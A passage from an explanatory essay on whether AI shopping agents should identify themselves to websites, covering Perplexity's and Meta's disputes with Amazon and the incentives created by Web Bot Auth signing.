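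Perplexity objects that if its agent identified itself, Amazon would use the information to block it, and Amazon is fairly open about this. Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying". Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and it earns money from advertisements that an agent may skip. A shopper who uses an agent to find the cheapest lamp gains nothing if the store can block every agent except its own. Her password manager and screen reader also act on pages for her, and nobody expects them to identify themselves to the store. EFF approved of the ruling on similar grounds, because the tool is operated by users rather than by Perplexity.

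Amazon's dispute with Meta supports both sides. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords and uses them from secure storage. Constantin adds that Amazon also objected to agents bypassing its personalized recommendations, and that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a notice that an unauthorized agent violated Amazon's conditions.

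Amazon's complaint about credentials would justify asking who operates an agent and how it stores passwords, while its complaint about recommendations is a reason to exclude agents altogether. That reason is weak from the customer's point of view, since she may have sent the agent to avoid the recommendations. Once a site can recognize an agent, it can act on either complaint.

Amazon evidently recognized Muse without its cooperation, so hiding an agent doesn't reliably protect it from a block. But operators still have an incentive to hide their agents, because Web Bot Auth can confirm which operator sent a signed request but can't establish that an unsigned one came from a human. If websites block the agents that sign and miss some of those that imitate Chrome, signing makes an agent more likely to be blocked. A website that wants agents to sign has to offer something in return, such as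 fewer interruptions or access that it denies to unidentified programs.
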